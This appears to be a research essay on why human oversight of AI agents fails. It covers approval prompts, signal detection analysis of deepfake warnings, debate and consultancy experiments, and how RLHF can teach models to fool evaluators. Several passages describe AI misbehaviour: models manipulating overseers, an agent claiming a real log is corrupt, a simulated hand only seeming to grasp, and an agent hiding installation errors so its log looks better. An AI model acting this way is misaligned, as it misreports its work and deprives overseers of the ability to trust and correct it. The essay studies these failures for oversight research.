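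Long use of AI agents may make oversight worse. In 1983, Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in which operators get less practice as a system does more by itself, and so are less prepared when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues argue in a position paper that this now applies to people who oversee AI agents. Much of their evidence comes from older kinds of automation or from studies of people who use chatbots to write. The argument is plausible for a programmer who has stopped reading code, but refusing a command that plainly deletes everything does not take years of experience.

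### Reasons for approving a dangerous command

The 910 testers who approved Anthropic's planted command may have done so for different reasons, and only some of them failed to suspect anything. Some probably clicked without reading. Others may have read the command without understanding it. Others may have understood it but assumed that the agent had a good reason, or thought that nothing in a test environment was worth protecting.

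In ordinary use, users may well not understand what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that prompts which told the user too little played a part in 31. A prompt shows the command rather than its effect. A request to run a script called "setup.py", for instance, looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. Even a thoroughly suspicious user might have no way to judge such a request. Lack of understanding explains less of Anthropic's result, since the planted commands were clearly dangerous, at least in the company's opinion.

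Anthropic's commercial interest also matters because the company both chose the commands and built the check to stop that kind of command. It did not publish how often the testers refused harmless commands, so readers cannot tell whether the few who refused were perceptive or just cautious. The result also does not apply to everyone. In an earlier post, Anthropic conceded that switching to the automated check is "arguably a regression" for people who carefully review every action.

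The experiment also had no group of testers who were warned that one of the prompts might be dangerous. Anthropic could have warned half of the testers, and asked everyone afterwards what the planted command would have done. If most of the warned testers had refused the command, the main problem would be that people do not read the prompts or do not suspect them. If the warned testers had refused it hardly more often than the others, the cause would have to be a lack of knowledge or concern, and the testers' answers would help to show which.

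## What a warning changes

If Anthropic had warned half of its testers, that half would probably have refused the dangerous command more often, but they might also have refused more harmless ones. To tell whether a warning improves people's judgment or only makes them refuse more often, both refusal rates are needed.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Psychologists separate these two effects with signal detection theory, which treats a judgement as a response to an amount of evidence, such as how unnatural a speaker's mouth looks in a video. Fakes look more unnatural on average, but some genuine videos look more unnatural than some fakes. On a graph, genuine videos therefore form one bell curve, and fakes form another, further to the right, that partly overlaps it. The judge sets a cut-off and calls everything beyond it fake.

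The hit rate is the share of the fakes' curve above the cut-off, and the false alarm rate is the share of the genuine videos' curve above it. A judge who lowers the cut-off gets more hits and more false alarms. To get more hits without more false alarms, the judge needs evidence that separates the curves better, which might come from looking more closely at the mouth.

The two formulas given earlier for airport screeners measure sensitivity and the criterion. Sensitivity, or d′ ("d prime"), is the distance in standard deviations between the peaks of the two curves. A judge with a d′ of 0 is guessing. The criterion, or c, is the distance from the midpoint between the peaks to the cut-off. A positive c means the judge leans towards calling things genuine, and a negative c means the opposite.

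Groh and colleagues did not calculate these values for their presidential deepfakes, but they follow from the published percentages for videos with sound and a text-to-speech voice:

| Viewers | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unalerted | 32.4% | 6% | 1.10 | 1.01 |
| Asked directly | 72% | 14% | 1.66 | 0.25 |

The unalerted viewers had a hit rate of 32.4% (z = −0.46) and a false alarm rate of 6% (z = −1.55). Their sensitivity, d′, is the difference between these z-scores, which is 1.10 when calculated from the unrounded scores. Their criterion, c, is half the sum of the z-scores with the sign reversed, or 1.01. Viewers who were asked a direct question had a much lower criterion and moderately higher sensitivity. If only the criterion had changed, the hit rate would have risen to about 62% and the false alarm rate to about 21%, so greater readiness to say "fake"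 accounts for roughly three-quarters of the 40-point difference in hits.

This split is approximate because the two rows come from different people doing different tasks. Someone who would click "fake" on a faint doubt may not think the doubt worth writing down.

Signal detection theory also assumes that every viewer weighs the evidence, while Levine's truth-default theory holds that many never start to. Suppose that unalerted viewers considered fakery on 45% of occasions and were then exactly as good at judging it as the alerted viewers. Their hit rate would be 45% of 72%, or 32.4%, and their false alarm rate would be 45% of 14%, or 6.3%. Both are almost exactly what Groh and colleagues observed. On this account, the direct question did not make viewers better at telling fakes from real material, and sensitivity only appeared to rise because the unalerted average included viewers who never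 considered fakery. The close match may be luck, but the high criterion of unalerted viewers does not prove that they demanded a lot of evidence, since many may never have asked themselves whether they were looking at a fake.

A weaker prompt had a less favourable effect. Seeing an obvious deepfake before the speeches seems to have made unalerted participants more suspicious without making them better at telling fabricated speeches from real ones. Across all formats, those who saw it first voiced suspicion of 7.4 percentage points more of the fabricated speeches and 6.3 points more of the real ones than those who saw it afterwards. The evidence for an increase is stronger for the real speeches (p = 0.001) than for the fabricated ones (p = 0.057). Suspicion of real speeches also started from a much lower level, so it probably more than doubled, while suspicion of fabricated ones rose by about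 half.

### General and specific warnings

The obvious deepfake worked much like a general warning that fakes exist, as opposed to a specific warning that a particular item is fake.

Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, tested a general warning about deepfakes. Their 1,396 participants watched a video of a fictional politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer before conventional medicine. The video was either a real recording of the actor or a deepfake version of it. For half of the participants, a message above the video warned that computers can now make people appear to say things they never said. Participants then rated on a seven-point scale whether the video was a deepfake. The warning raised the average rating by 0.5 points for the deepfake and 0.73 points for the real recording.

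The warning lowered viewers' criterion for calling a video fake but did not improve their sensitivity. However, the deepfake was a computer-generated copy of the actor's face laid over his own, and viewers could not tell the two versions apart without a warning. The difference was so slight that a warning could not have helped them see it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a warning makes people doubt genuine videos, but weak evidence that it never helps them find fakes.

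A second experiment used only a real video. In a 2002 debate, the Republican politician Mitt Romney promised to protect a woman's right to choose, an unusual position for his party. Among 1,925 people who knew he was a Republican, the same warning raised the share who thought the clip was a deepfake from 24.2% to 34.6%. People who had received the warning were also 14.1 percentage points less likely to mark as true that Romney had ever supported access to abortion, though they had watched him say so a few minutes earlier. The warning was alarming and stood directly above the clip, and Ternovski and colleagues caution that other ways of informing people may do less damage.

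Earlier research on lies between people found a similar trade-off. According to Levine, suspicion makes judges better at identifying lies but worse at identifying truths, and the gains and losses cancel out. They would not cancel out if most messages were honest.

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), at the University of Bristol, compared both kinds of warning in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*. Participants watched a one-minute video in which a fictional local official, John Carter, seemed to admit on hidden camera that he had taken a bribe. Some saw a real recording of an actor, and others saw a version with another actor's face. The general warning was to be aware that deepfakes exist, while the specific one was that this video had been flagged as a deepfake. The table gives the share of each group who judged Carter guilty because of what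 they saw in the video.

| Warning | Deepfake | Real video |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 89.7% |
| General | 62.5% | 82.1% |
| Specific | 47.1% | 65.8% |

Unlike the warnings in the experiments by Ternovski and colleagues, the general warning did not make viewers more likely to call the video a deepfake, but it did make them less sure that Carter was guilty. Clark and Lewandowsky conclude that general warnings increase cynicism and that platforms should avoid them altogether. Their results give this advice only limited support, since the general warning reduced reliance on the deepfake by 24 points and on the real video by only 8. With 37 to 40 people in each of these groups, the difference between the two reductions could easily be due to chance, but the results leave open the possibility that a general warning does more good than harm.

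The specific warning convinced most people who saw the deepfake that it was fake. It also made people more likely to call the real video a deepfake when the researchers falsely labelled it as one. Viewers who trust a specific warning rely on the judgement of whoever wrote it, including that person's mistakes. A specific warning can help an overseer only after someone else has caught the manipulation, so an overseer who is the first to see an agent's output can receive only a general warning.

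Specific warnings may also affect how people judge unlabelled items. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) describes conflicting evidence. Some researchers have found that labels on misleading items lead people to assume that unlabelled ones are accurate, which would be dangerous if the labeller misses a lot. Others have found that warnings about AI-generated content lower trust in both true and false items.

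### The liar's dividend

People who are ready to doubt genuine recordings are easier to mislead with a false denial. In 2019, Chesney and Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit someone gains by dismissing real evidence as fake. People can also doubt real evidence when no one has lied about it. Ternovski and colleagues recount how police in Pennsylvania accused a woman of making a deepfake of cheerleaders vaping. Forensic experts found no sign of manipulation, and the arresting officer said he had relied on his "naked eye".

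Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, measured how much support politicians gain by falsely calling a true story misinformation. In five experiments, more than 15,000 American adults learned of a politician's real scandal and then read an invented response. In some versions the politician either stressed how hard it is to know what is true or blamed opponents for spreading lies. When participants had read about the scandal, both kinds of false claim won the politician more support than an apology or silence. The claims mostly failed when participants had watched the scandal on video.

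People may have become less trusting of video since those experiments, or the videos used in them may have been too familiar to deny, according to *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026). In its experiment, 182 people in Germany watched a genuine clip of one of two little-known American politicians slurring their words during a speech, with the claim that the politician was drunk. They then read either an apology or a false statement that the clip was a deepfake. Those who read the false statement rated the politician's leadership ability about 1.2 points higher on a seven-point scale, and were more inclined to think the clip had been manipulated.

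This is weaker evidence against Schiff and colleagues than it seems, because the comparison is with an apology. An apology confirms that the politician was drunk, so the admission may account for much of the gap. Schiff and colleagues compared false claims about videos with no response at all. Grohmann and colleagues also estimated that viewers' belief that the clip was fake accounted for only 0.20 of the 1.22 points.

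In AI oversight, the evidence at risk would be logs, transcripts and test results. A developer who has learned to distrust such records might dismiss a genuine log of an agent deleting files, particularly if the agent suggests that the log is corrupt. The written scandals are probably the better guide to how easily this could happen, since a log is text and lacks the persuasiveness of video.

### When manipulation is rare

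At least a fifth of the speeches in every experiment by Groh and colleagues were fabricated. Most overseers probably meet manipulated outputs far less often, and a warning then costs much more in false alarms for each success. Lewis and colleagues give a formula for the chance that an item is fake when a viewer believes it is, which is Bayes' rule again:

share of alarms that are right = (hit rate × share manipulated) / (hit rate × share manipulated + false alarm rate × share genuine)

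If the alerted viewers of the presidential videos kept the same hit and false alarm rates as fakes became rarer, the results would be:

| Share manipulated | Alarms that are right | False alarms per true catch |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 0.2 |
| 10% | 36% | 2 |
| 1% | 5% | 19 |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 194 |

If one item in a set of 1,000 is manipulated, the alerted viewer raises about 140 false alarms and has a 72% chance of catching the manipulated one. An overseer whose first hundred suspicions were all wrong would probably stop acting on them.

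Alarms would be almost as unreliable without a warning, since unalerted viewers would raise about 185 false alarms per catch. Lewis and colleagues note that a warning can improve the detection of fakes while making people worse at recognising genuine videos, so its net effect depends on which change is larger. Here the two nearly balance, because the hit rate is a little over five times the false alarm rate with or without a direct question. Warned viewers raise more alarms, but each alarm is about as reliable. Per 1,000 items, the warning adds 80 false alarms and raises the chance of catching the fake by 40 percentage points.

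Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on what happens after an alarm. Resolving 194 false alarms with five-minute checks would take only about 16 hours, but the tradeoff is terrible if every alarm leads to an accusation against a colleague or a halted project.

The rates would not stay the same, because people who rarely find a target raise their criterion, but that does not solve the problem. If the alerted viewers kept their sensitivity of 1.66 and raised their criterion to 2, they would have about 19 false alarms per catch instead of 194, but they would miss 88% of the fakes. To keep the 72% hit rate with only one false alarm per catch, they would need a sensitivity of about 3.8, more than twice what they had.

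A judge can reach sensitivity in that range when it can examine more than surface appearance. Anthropic's two-stage check for dangerous commands, with 83% hits and 0.4% false alarms, has a d′ of about 3.6. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, it would raise about five false alarms per catch. Recognising a destructive command is a different and perhaps easier task than recognising a fake video, so these figures don't show that software is better at judging manipulation. But the first stage alone, with 93% hits and 8.5% false alarms, has a d′ of about 2.8, and the slower second stage adds the rest. A warning that prompts a person to take a similar second look could therefore raise sensitivity, whereas one that only makes the person uneasy will mostly lower the criterion.

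### Influence that survives the warning

A fake item may still influence a judge who has been warned about it and correctly concludes that it is fake. In their first experiment, Clark and Lewandowsky showed the deepfake of John Carter to 75 people with a specific warning, and 52 of them accepted that it was fake. Of those 52, 28 (53.8%) still judged Carter guilty because of what he had seemed to say. That left 24 of the 75 viewers, about a third, who recognised the fake and did not use it to judge him guilty. In a control group of 100 people, who heard slot-machine noise in place of the incriminating words, 12% judged him guilty on the basis of the video.

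The result was similar in the second experiment, where 44.7% of the 47 people who had received either warning and believed the video was fake still relied on it. In the third, the video showed an AI-generated vegan influencer admitting that someone had seen her eating meat. Of the 30 viewers who had read and believed the specific warning, half still concluded from the video that the story was true.

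These viewers may have been less irrational than they seem. Carter existed only in the experiment, and the viewers knew almost nothing about him beyond the video. Some may have answered as they would about a film character, who can be guilty in the story even though everyone knows an actor is speaking. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they cannot rule this out.

In two experiments by Spearing and colleagues, each with 1,250 people in the UK, participants read a briefing about a fictional hit-and-run accident. Most then watched a deepfake in which a supposed witness named a local politician as the driver. People who had read a specific warning thought the politician less likely to be guilty than unwarned viewers did, but more likely than people who had read only the briefing did. In the second experiment, some participants were also told that the witness had fraud convictions. Even together,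 this information and the warning removed only about half of the video's influence.

Part of the remaining influence could be reasonable. The warning described the content as "likely to be false", so a viewer might still see a 20% chance that a real witness named the politician. That viewer should suspect him more than someone who has heard no accusation. The experiments cannot distinguish this reasonable suspicion from a failure to discard false information. Spearing and colleagues suggest that the influence also lasts because people dislike gaps in a story. Viewers who reject the accusation no longer know who was driving, and the politician is the only suspect anyone has mentioned.

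A manipulated video may damage a person's reputation even when viewers doubt it. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes a study in which American and Dutch participants found altered videos of politicians far less believable than genuine articles, but still thought less of the politicians.

An overseer could easily end up in a similar position. A programmer who discovers that an agent invented its test results should go back to not knowing whether the code works, but may still feel that most of it is probably fine because the report was detailed and confident. A correction may help. Spearing and colleagues cite an experiment in which warning readers that AI systems make errors did not, on its own, reduce the influence of a misleading AI-written article. When readers received both the warning and a later correction, the article's influence disappeared.

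Warnings about AI-written persuasion and advice have also had disappointing results. Clark and Lewandowsky cite one study in which warnings did not significantly weaken political messages tailored to the reader, and another in which warnings did not significantly change how far people followed a language model's moral advice. Similarly, shoppers in the study by Salvi and colleagues chose sponsored books almost as often when the chatbot labelled them as sponsored as when it did not.

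A writing assistant influences people while they are putting their own views into words. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people were asked to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an AI assistant set up to favour one side. The assistant changed what these people wrote and shifted the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

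Knowing about such a slant may not be enough to make people reject it. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 2,939 people write paragraphs about politics with and without AI. Readers thought the writers were more opinionated, competent and positive when the text was AI-assisted. The writers objected to many of these distortions but still preferred the AI-assisted text after learning about them. The researchers then used the data to train models that reduced the unwanted distortions, but writers were less willing to accept the text these models produced.

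These writers have a reason to put up with some distortion if they seem more competent, whereas the people who convicted John Carter on a video they knew was fake had nothing to gain from believing him guilty. That may be a fair trade for the writers, but it also affects their audience. A further 8,798 readers trusted AI-assisted writers more, and found the AI's writing more persuasive when it distorted more.

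## What judges are told in scalable oversight experiments

In experiments on scalable oversight, the judge usually sees two answers, knows that one is wrong and has to work out which. This implicitly warns every judge to look for a flaw. The experiments can therefore show how well people judge an AI system's arguments when they are looking for a flaw, but not how often they would look for one without the warning.

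### Debate and consultancy

In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers before a judge who knows less than they do. Each side gains by exposing the other's false claims. If lying is harder than refuting a lie, the honest side should usually win, and training models to win debates would also train them to tell the truth.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) compared debate with a baseline called consultancy, in which a single expert, the consultant, argues for one answer while the judge asks questions. The consultant is randomly assigned an answer to defend, and it is wrong half the time. Michael and colleagues intended this as a worst case of RLHF, in which people also rate the output of one expert they cannot fully check.

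The experts and judges were 19 people, including 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team. The questions were about science fiction stories that only the experts could read, though they could show the judge short, verified quotations. Judges picked the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. When GPT-4 replaced the experts, debate lost its advantage, apparently because GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges. Judges were right 87% of the time when it defended a wrong answer, compared with 74% when it defended a right one.

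*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used similar stories, with the newer GPT-4-Turbo as the expert. This time, both human and AI judges were clearly more accurate with debate than with consultancy. Selecting more persuasive arguments made AI judges more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancies.

Two later experiments used judges who already had views on the subject. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), by Rahman and colleagues, recruited people with mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 and found debate more accurate than consultancy in both groups. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), by Carro, Mester and colleagues, asked people about developments such as nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. About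 half of those who read a debate began with a false belief about the general topic.

| Experiment | Expert | Judges | Accuracy without help | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Humans | Humans | not measured | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | Humans | not measured | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Humans | 60% | 78% | 88% |
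| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | Humans | 51% (consultancy group), 41% (debate group) | 49% | 58% |

The experiment in the last row is the most recent, but its results are less encouraging than the title suggests. The debate group improved significantly from a low starting point, but with only 92 judges, its final score of 58% is not clearly better than guessing. The nine-point gap between the two groups' final scores could also be due to chance. Unlike the judges in the older experiments, these judges had no verified quotations to rely on.

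In an experiment by Carro and colleagues, judges were no more accurate after consultancy than before, but their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. Rahman and colleagues found that among people with mainstream views who stayed wrong, confidence rose about twice as much after consultancy as after debate.

### What the judges knew

The judges in the experiment by Michael and colleagues knew a great deal about their chances of being misled. The researchers told everyone how the questions and answers had been produced. Before each debate, judges stated how likely they thought each answer was, and in 91% of debates they put both between 45% and 55%. They also learned the right answer after every session, so they could tell when they had been fooled. In discussions, judges said that consultancies felt harder because they could not tell whether the consultant was "blatantly lying or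 deliberately hiding relevant information", so they were already considering manipulation.

Khan and colleagues ran each consultancy once for the right answer and once for the wrong one, to produce "the same 50/50 prior as debate". Human judges also had a training phase with feedback, where they could learn how often consultants were wrong. Both human and AI judges were told to trust only quotations that a program had matched to the story. The AI judges sometimes believed unverified quotations anyway, so an instruction does not guarantee that an AI overseer will act on it.

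All the judges in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), by Kenton and colleagues, were AI models. Each judge either questioned a consultant that argued for one of two options or read a debate between two models defending opposite options. Carro and colleagues directly raised the possibility of error in the prompts for their own AI judges, telling the judge of a consultancy to probe any reasoning it believed was flawed and to make inconsistencies obvious.

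The human judges in that experiment got a more neutral introduction. They were told on screen that Debater 1 would argue for Statement 1 and Debater 2 for Statement 2, and were asked to read carefully. The introduction did not mention lying, but the two statements contradicted each other, so the judges knew that one debater was defending a falsehood.

Unlike an unalerted overseer, these judges therefore began by considering that the output might have been manipulated, and they had a high prior for it. In the earlier example, one clue raised suspicion from 1% to only 17%. The same clue would raise it to 95% for a judge who starts at 50%.

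A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, dishonest human consultants deceived judges 40% of the time, so judges caught them 60% of the time. If only 22% of the judges had thought to question the consultant, and those judges had still caught 60% of the deception, the overall catch rate would have been about 13%. The 22% is roughly the share of people who reported bias in the openly pushy bookshop chatbot. Nobody knows whether that figure carries over, and people can also reject a wrong answer because it conflicts with something they know. An experiment can't show whether the true rate is nearer 13% or 60% unless it includes judges who haven't been alerted to possible deception.

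The researchers alerted the judges in both debate and consultancy, but this makes the comparison fair only if the alert helps equally in both. It probably helps more in consultancy, because a debate judge who hasn't been alerted still hears from the opponent what is wrong with an answer, and a consultancy judge has no opponent to hear it from. Without the alert, accuracy would therefore probably fall further in consultancy than in debate. If so, the experiments overstate how well people can oversee a single model and understate how much an opponent would help them.

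Something similar applies when developers use debate to produce training rewards. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the judge sees a problem, a proposed answer and an AI critic's position or argument, and the critic can raise a doubt the judge would have missed.

### When the model picks its own side

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge of a consultancy. But a real chatbot gives its own answer rather than defending one chosen at random, and that answer is usually right if the model is good.

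A judge's best strategy depends on how often consultants are right. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, judges rejected 60% of the human consultants' wrong answers. Their overall accuracy was 74%, which implies that they accepted about 88% of the right ones. Believing every consultant would have made them right only 50% of the time. But if the consultants had been right more than about 83% of the time, believing all of them would have been more accurate than questioning them carefully. Judges who knew the consultants were right that often would presumably have trusted them more and caught fewer wrong answers.

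In open consultancy, the model chooses which answer to defend. Fabien Roger coined the term in 2024 for a training method in which the model's reward is an evaluator's estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. Kenton and colleagues used the term more broadly, without the training. They also tested open debate and tracked how often the judge sided with the debater defending the model's preferred answer.

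The AI judges followed the model's choice more often in open consultancy than in open debate, so training on judgements from open consultancy is more likely to reward the model's wrong answers. However, debate did not consistently make judges more accurate, because judges in debates also rejected more of the model's right answers.

Open consultancy is closer to real use because the judge has a good reason to trust the model. An assigned consultant is wrong so often that the judge has no reason to believe it without evidence. A model that is right three times out of four deserves some trust, but it is difficult for the judge to withdraw that trust when the model is wrong.

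### Judges who knew that the model was usually right

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested open consultancy on people in two studies. Participants in both studies knew that the model was usually but not always right.

In the first study, 192 participants each answered four two-choice questions. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants estimated how likely each answer was to be correct, discussed the question with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, and then revised their estimate. When asked directly beforehand, GPT-3.5 had answered three of each person's four questions correctly and one incorrectly.

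The instructions warned participants that the assistant would sometimes make things up, and a short quiz checked that they understood how reliable it was. The instructions also suggested ways to cross-examine the assistant, such as resetting the conversation to see whether it contradicted itself.

Talking to GPT-3.5 raised participants' accuracy from about 55% to 71%, but they would have reached 75% by accepting its original answers. They got 72 of the 192 questions GPT-3.5 had got wrong right in the end, but the overall score implies that they missed about 100 of the 576 it had answered correctly.

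Not all of the 72 successes came from participants' skill at finding errors. In 20 of them, GPT-3.5 changed its answer during the conversation and supported the right one. In 40, participants caught it in contradictions or pieced together the answer from what it told them. Those 40 are about a fifth of the questions GPT-3.5 had originally got wrong, even though participants knew it made mistakes and had received advice on how to find them. A deceptive model that stayed consistent would probably be harder to catch.

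Half of the participants first read two arguments by GPT-3.5, one for each answer. They were 73% accurate overall, compared with 69% for the others, and the planned tests showed no significant benefit. However, they were significantly more accurate on the questions that GPT-3.5 had got wrong. They also moved less towards its preferred answer in general. Recchia and colleagues did not find that this made them less accurate when GPT-3.5 was right.

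Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison in advance, so it needs to be replicated. It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the arguments themselves, because only this half received the warning that "at least one of the arguments has at least one problem", such as bad logic or an invented fact. That warning is more pointed than the one everybody received. An extra group that got the warning without the arguments would have shown whether people needed to read the other side or only to hear that something was wrong.

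### Twenty minutes of research

The second study gave people more time and better tools. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the UK to answer 48 questions each over several weeks, on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban translation. For each question, participants gave an initial estimate, a second after reading an answer by GPT-4, and a final one after researching the question online for about 20 minutes. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, and the researchers told participants in the instructions that the answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

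Half of the participants also received a list of questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its own answer. The list did not help, as participants who had it were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those who did not. In the first wave of 67 people, those with the list did slightly but significantly worse. Experts thought that only about 40% of the questions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction, so a better list might have helped.

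A separate group of ten people researched the questions without AI help, and they were also right 73% of the time. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, but another two scored 50% and 58%. The group is too small to show that people do better alone, but their 20 minutes of research was about as accurate as accepting GPT-4's answer.

Most worryingly, when GPT-4's answer was wrong, participants were on average even more confident in it after their research than they had been just after reading it. This also happened in the second wave, when each correct answer earned a $15 bonus. Confidence rose more when GPT-4 was right, so the research was of some use.

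Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. A wrong answer can contain many true statements, and participants may have counted each one they verified as support for the conclusion. The questions could also have been hard and the online sources misleading. Results from the ten people who worked without AI could help decide between these explanations. If they also became more confident in the same wrong answers, GPT-4 would not be the cause.

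Evaluators may show this bias even when the model has not given an answer. Recchia and colleagues warn of "implicit consultancy", in which evaluators can guess what the model would claim and lean towards believing it. For example, someone assessing whether a powerful model is safe knows that it will probably claim to be safe, and may work for a company that would like that to be true.

### A second look at an optimistic result

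In 2022, Bowman and colleagues reported that people who could chat with a language model answered difficult questions better than unaided people or the model alone. This suggested that ordinary conversation might be enough for people to oversee a model that knew more than they did. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found a less hopeful pattern in one of the two tasks, a test of factual knowledge.

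On that test, people who reached the right answer sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who reached a wrong one. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. If cross-examination had been exposing the model's mistakes, longer conversations might have led to better answers. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's. This approach combines the person's knowledge with the model's without requiring anyone to evaluate an argument, and it will work less well as models come to know everything their overseers know.

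The pattern does not prove this, because people probably talk longer about harder questions, which they are also more likely to get wrong. Conversation length made no difference to accuracy on the other task, which tested reading comprehension. The reanalysis therefore casts doubt on the optimistic interpretation of the factual test but leaves the reading comprehension result largely unexplained.

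Recchia and colleagues also knew of no published test with human judges and a modern frontier model in which an oversight method had beaten open consultancy. The later experiment by Carro and colleagues is not such a test, because their consultant had to defend an assigned answer.

### Told of error, not of manipulation

The participants in both of Recchia and colleagues' studies knew that the model made mistakes, but nobody suggested that it might be trying to mislead them. This is a weaker warning than judges get in an ordinary consultancy experiment, and it may lead people to check the wrong things. The first wave of freelancers were told to spend any leftover time verifying specific claims in GPT-4's answer. That could backfire if the answer were designed to mislead, because a clever manipulator would choose claims that pass verification.

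The list of research questions also came from the model under evaluation, so a manipulative model could have used it to steer people away from evidence that the answer was wrong. A person who suspected manipulation would have had reason to ignore the list and start from an independent source, as the ten people without AI had to do.

This study shows that people who know a model can be wrong may still miss its errors. It does not show how they would fare against deliberate manipulation, because GPT-4 was not instructed to deceive anyone and its wrong answers were presumably honest mistakes.

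### Could real overseers have the same briefing?

A defender of these experiments could answer that a company can give its staff the same warning that researchers give their judges, so the accuracy of warned judges may be the right figure to use for real overseers. This is partly true, because a briefing is easy to give and makes overseers at least aware that a model may mislead them.

Researchers can brief judges accurately because they decide how often the expert is wrong. Michael and colleagues set the rate at one half, and Recchia and colleagues set it at one quarter. Nobody knows how often a model in everyday use produces manipulated outputs.

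If a company copied the laboratory briefing and told overseers to expect a wrong answer half the time, it would usually be exaggerating the risk. If only one answer in 100 were manipulated, overseers who behaved like the judges in Michael and colleagues' study would reject about 20 good answers for every manipulated one they caught, much like the alerted viewers of the presidential deepfakes.

A vaguer briefing, such as "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", would avoid the exaggeration but give overseers no idea how carefully to check. It is true both of a model that is wrong once in four answers and of one that is wrong once in 10,000. In the studies by Recchia and colleagues, participants who were given this briefing mostly moved towards the model's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

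Laboratory judges also work in conditions that make it easier to act on a briefing. Those in the first study by Recchia and colleagues typically spent seven minutes on each of four questions, and those in the study by Michael and colleagues were told the correct answer after every session. Real overseers may have hundreds of outputs to approve and rarely hear which ones were bad. Bodkin and colleagues know of no research on how to extend human oversight to such volumes.

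If a company had experts check a random sample of outputs, it would get only a partial idea of the true rate of manipulation, because the experts can count only the manipulation they recognise. A briefing based on their findings would tend to understate the risk most where the manipulation was hardest to recognise.

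## What a model learns from evaluators who do not suspect it

RLHF makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high rating. If an overseer mistakenly approves a manipulated output and a developer trains the model on that approval, the model becomes more likely to produce similar outputs. Evaluators who never consider manipulation can therefore train a model to manipulate them, even if nobody intends this.

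### The hand that seemed to grasp

The simulated robot hand that only seemed to grasp a ball comes from OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), an early demonstration of RLHF. The program began by moving at random, and a person occasionally picked the better of two short video clips of its behaviour. One person taught a simulated figure to do a backflip with about 900 such choices, made in less than an hour.

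In the grasping task, the robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object. Learning this doesn't require any intent to deceive. Suppose a hand moving at random often ends up in front of the object and very rarely closes around it. If evaluators can't tell these apart and reward both, the easier movement earns rewards more often, so training makes it more common.

The result differs from ordinary mistakes, which can occur even where the evaluator will see them, because training on ratings removes visible mistakes and leaves the ones that evaluators miss.

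OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped evaluators judge depth. Evaluators could then see when the hand had missed, without having to suspect anything. But the researchers had to notice the problem before they could add the lines, and a false claim in a long report is much harder to notice than an empty hand.

### What the evaluator thinks happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, describe the problem mathematically. In their model, the evaluator sees only part of what an AI system does, such as a log file. Several courses of events could have produced the same log. The evaluator gives each of them a probability and values the log at the average:

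perceived value of a log = Σ (probability the evaluator gives a course of events × true value of that course of events)

When comparing two logs, the evaluator usually prefers the one with the higher perceived value. The chance of choosing the first is

1 / (1 + e^(−β × (perceived value of first − perceived value of second)))

where a larger β means more consistent choices. With enough choices, RLHF can work out the differences in perceived value, but it treats them as differences in true value. It therefore trains the model to do whatever looks best to the evaluator.

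Lang and colleagues describe an agent that installs graphics drivers and may then try to install CUDA, a program for running calculations on graphics cards. The agent earns 1 point for the drivers and another 10 for CUDA, but loses 5 if it tries to install CUDA and fails. It can also suppress error messages, and it loses 6 points instead of 5 if it hides a failure this way. A successful installation always appears in the log, so if the log doesn't mention CUDA, the agent either never tried to install it or failed and hid the error.

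Suppose the installation works half the time, and the evaluator thinks a silent log is equally likely to mean no attempt or a hidden failure. The evaluator then values the silent log at −2, the average of 1 for no attempt and −5 for a hidden failure. A visible failure is worth −4, so hiding the error raises the perceived value by 2 points but makes the true outcome 1 point worse.

| What the agent does after installing the drivers | True average value | Perceived average value |
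|---|---|---|
| Tries CUDA and shows any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any error | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 |

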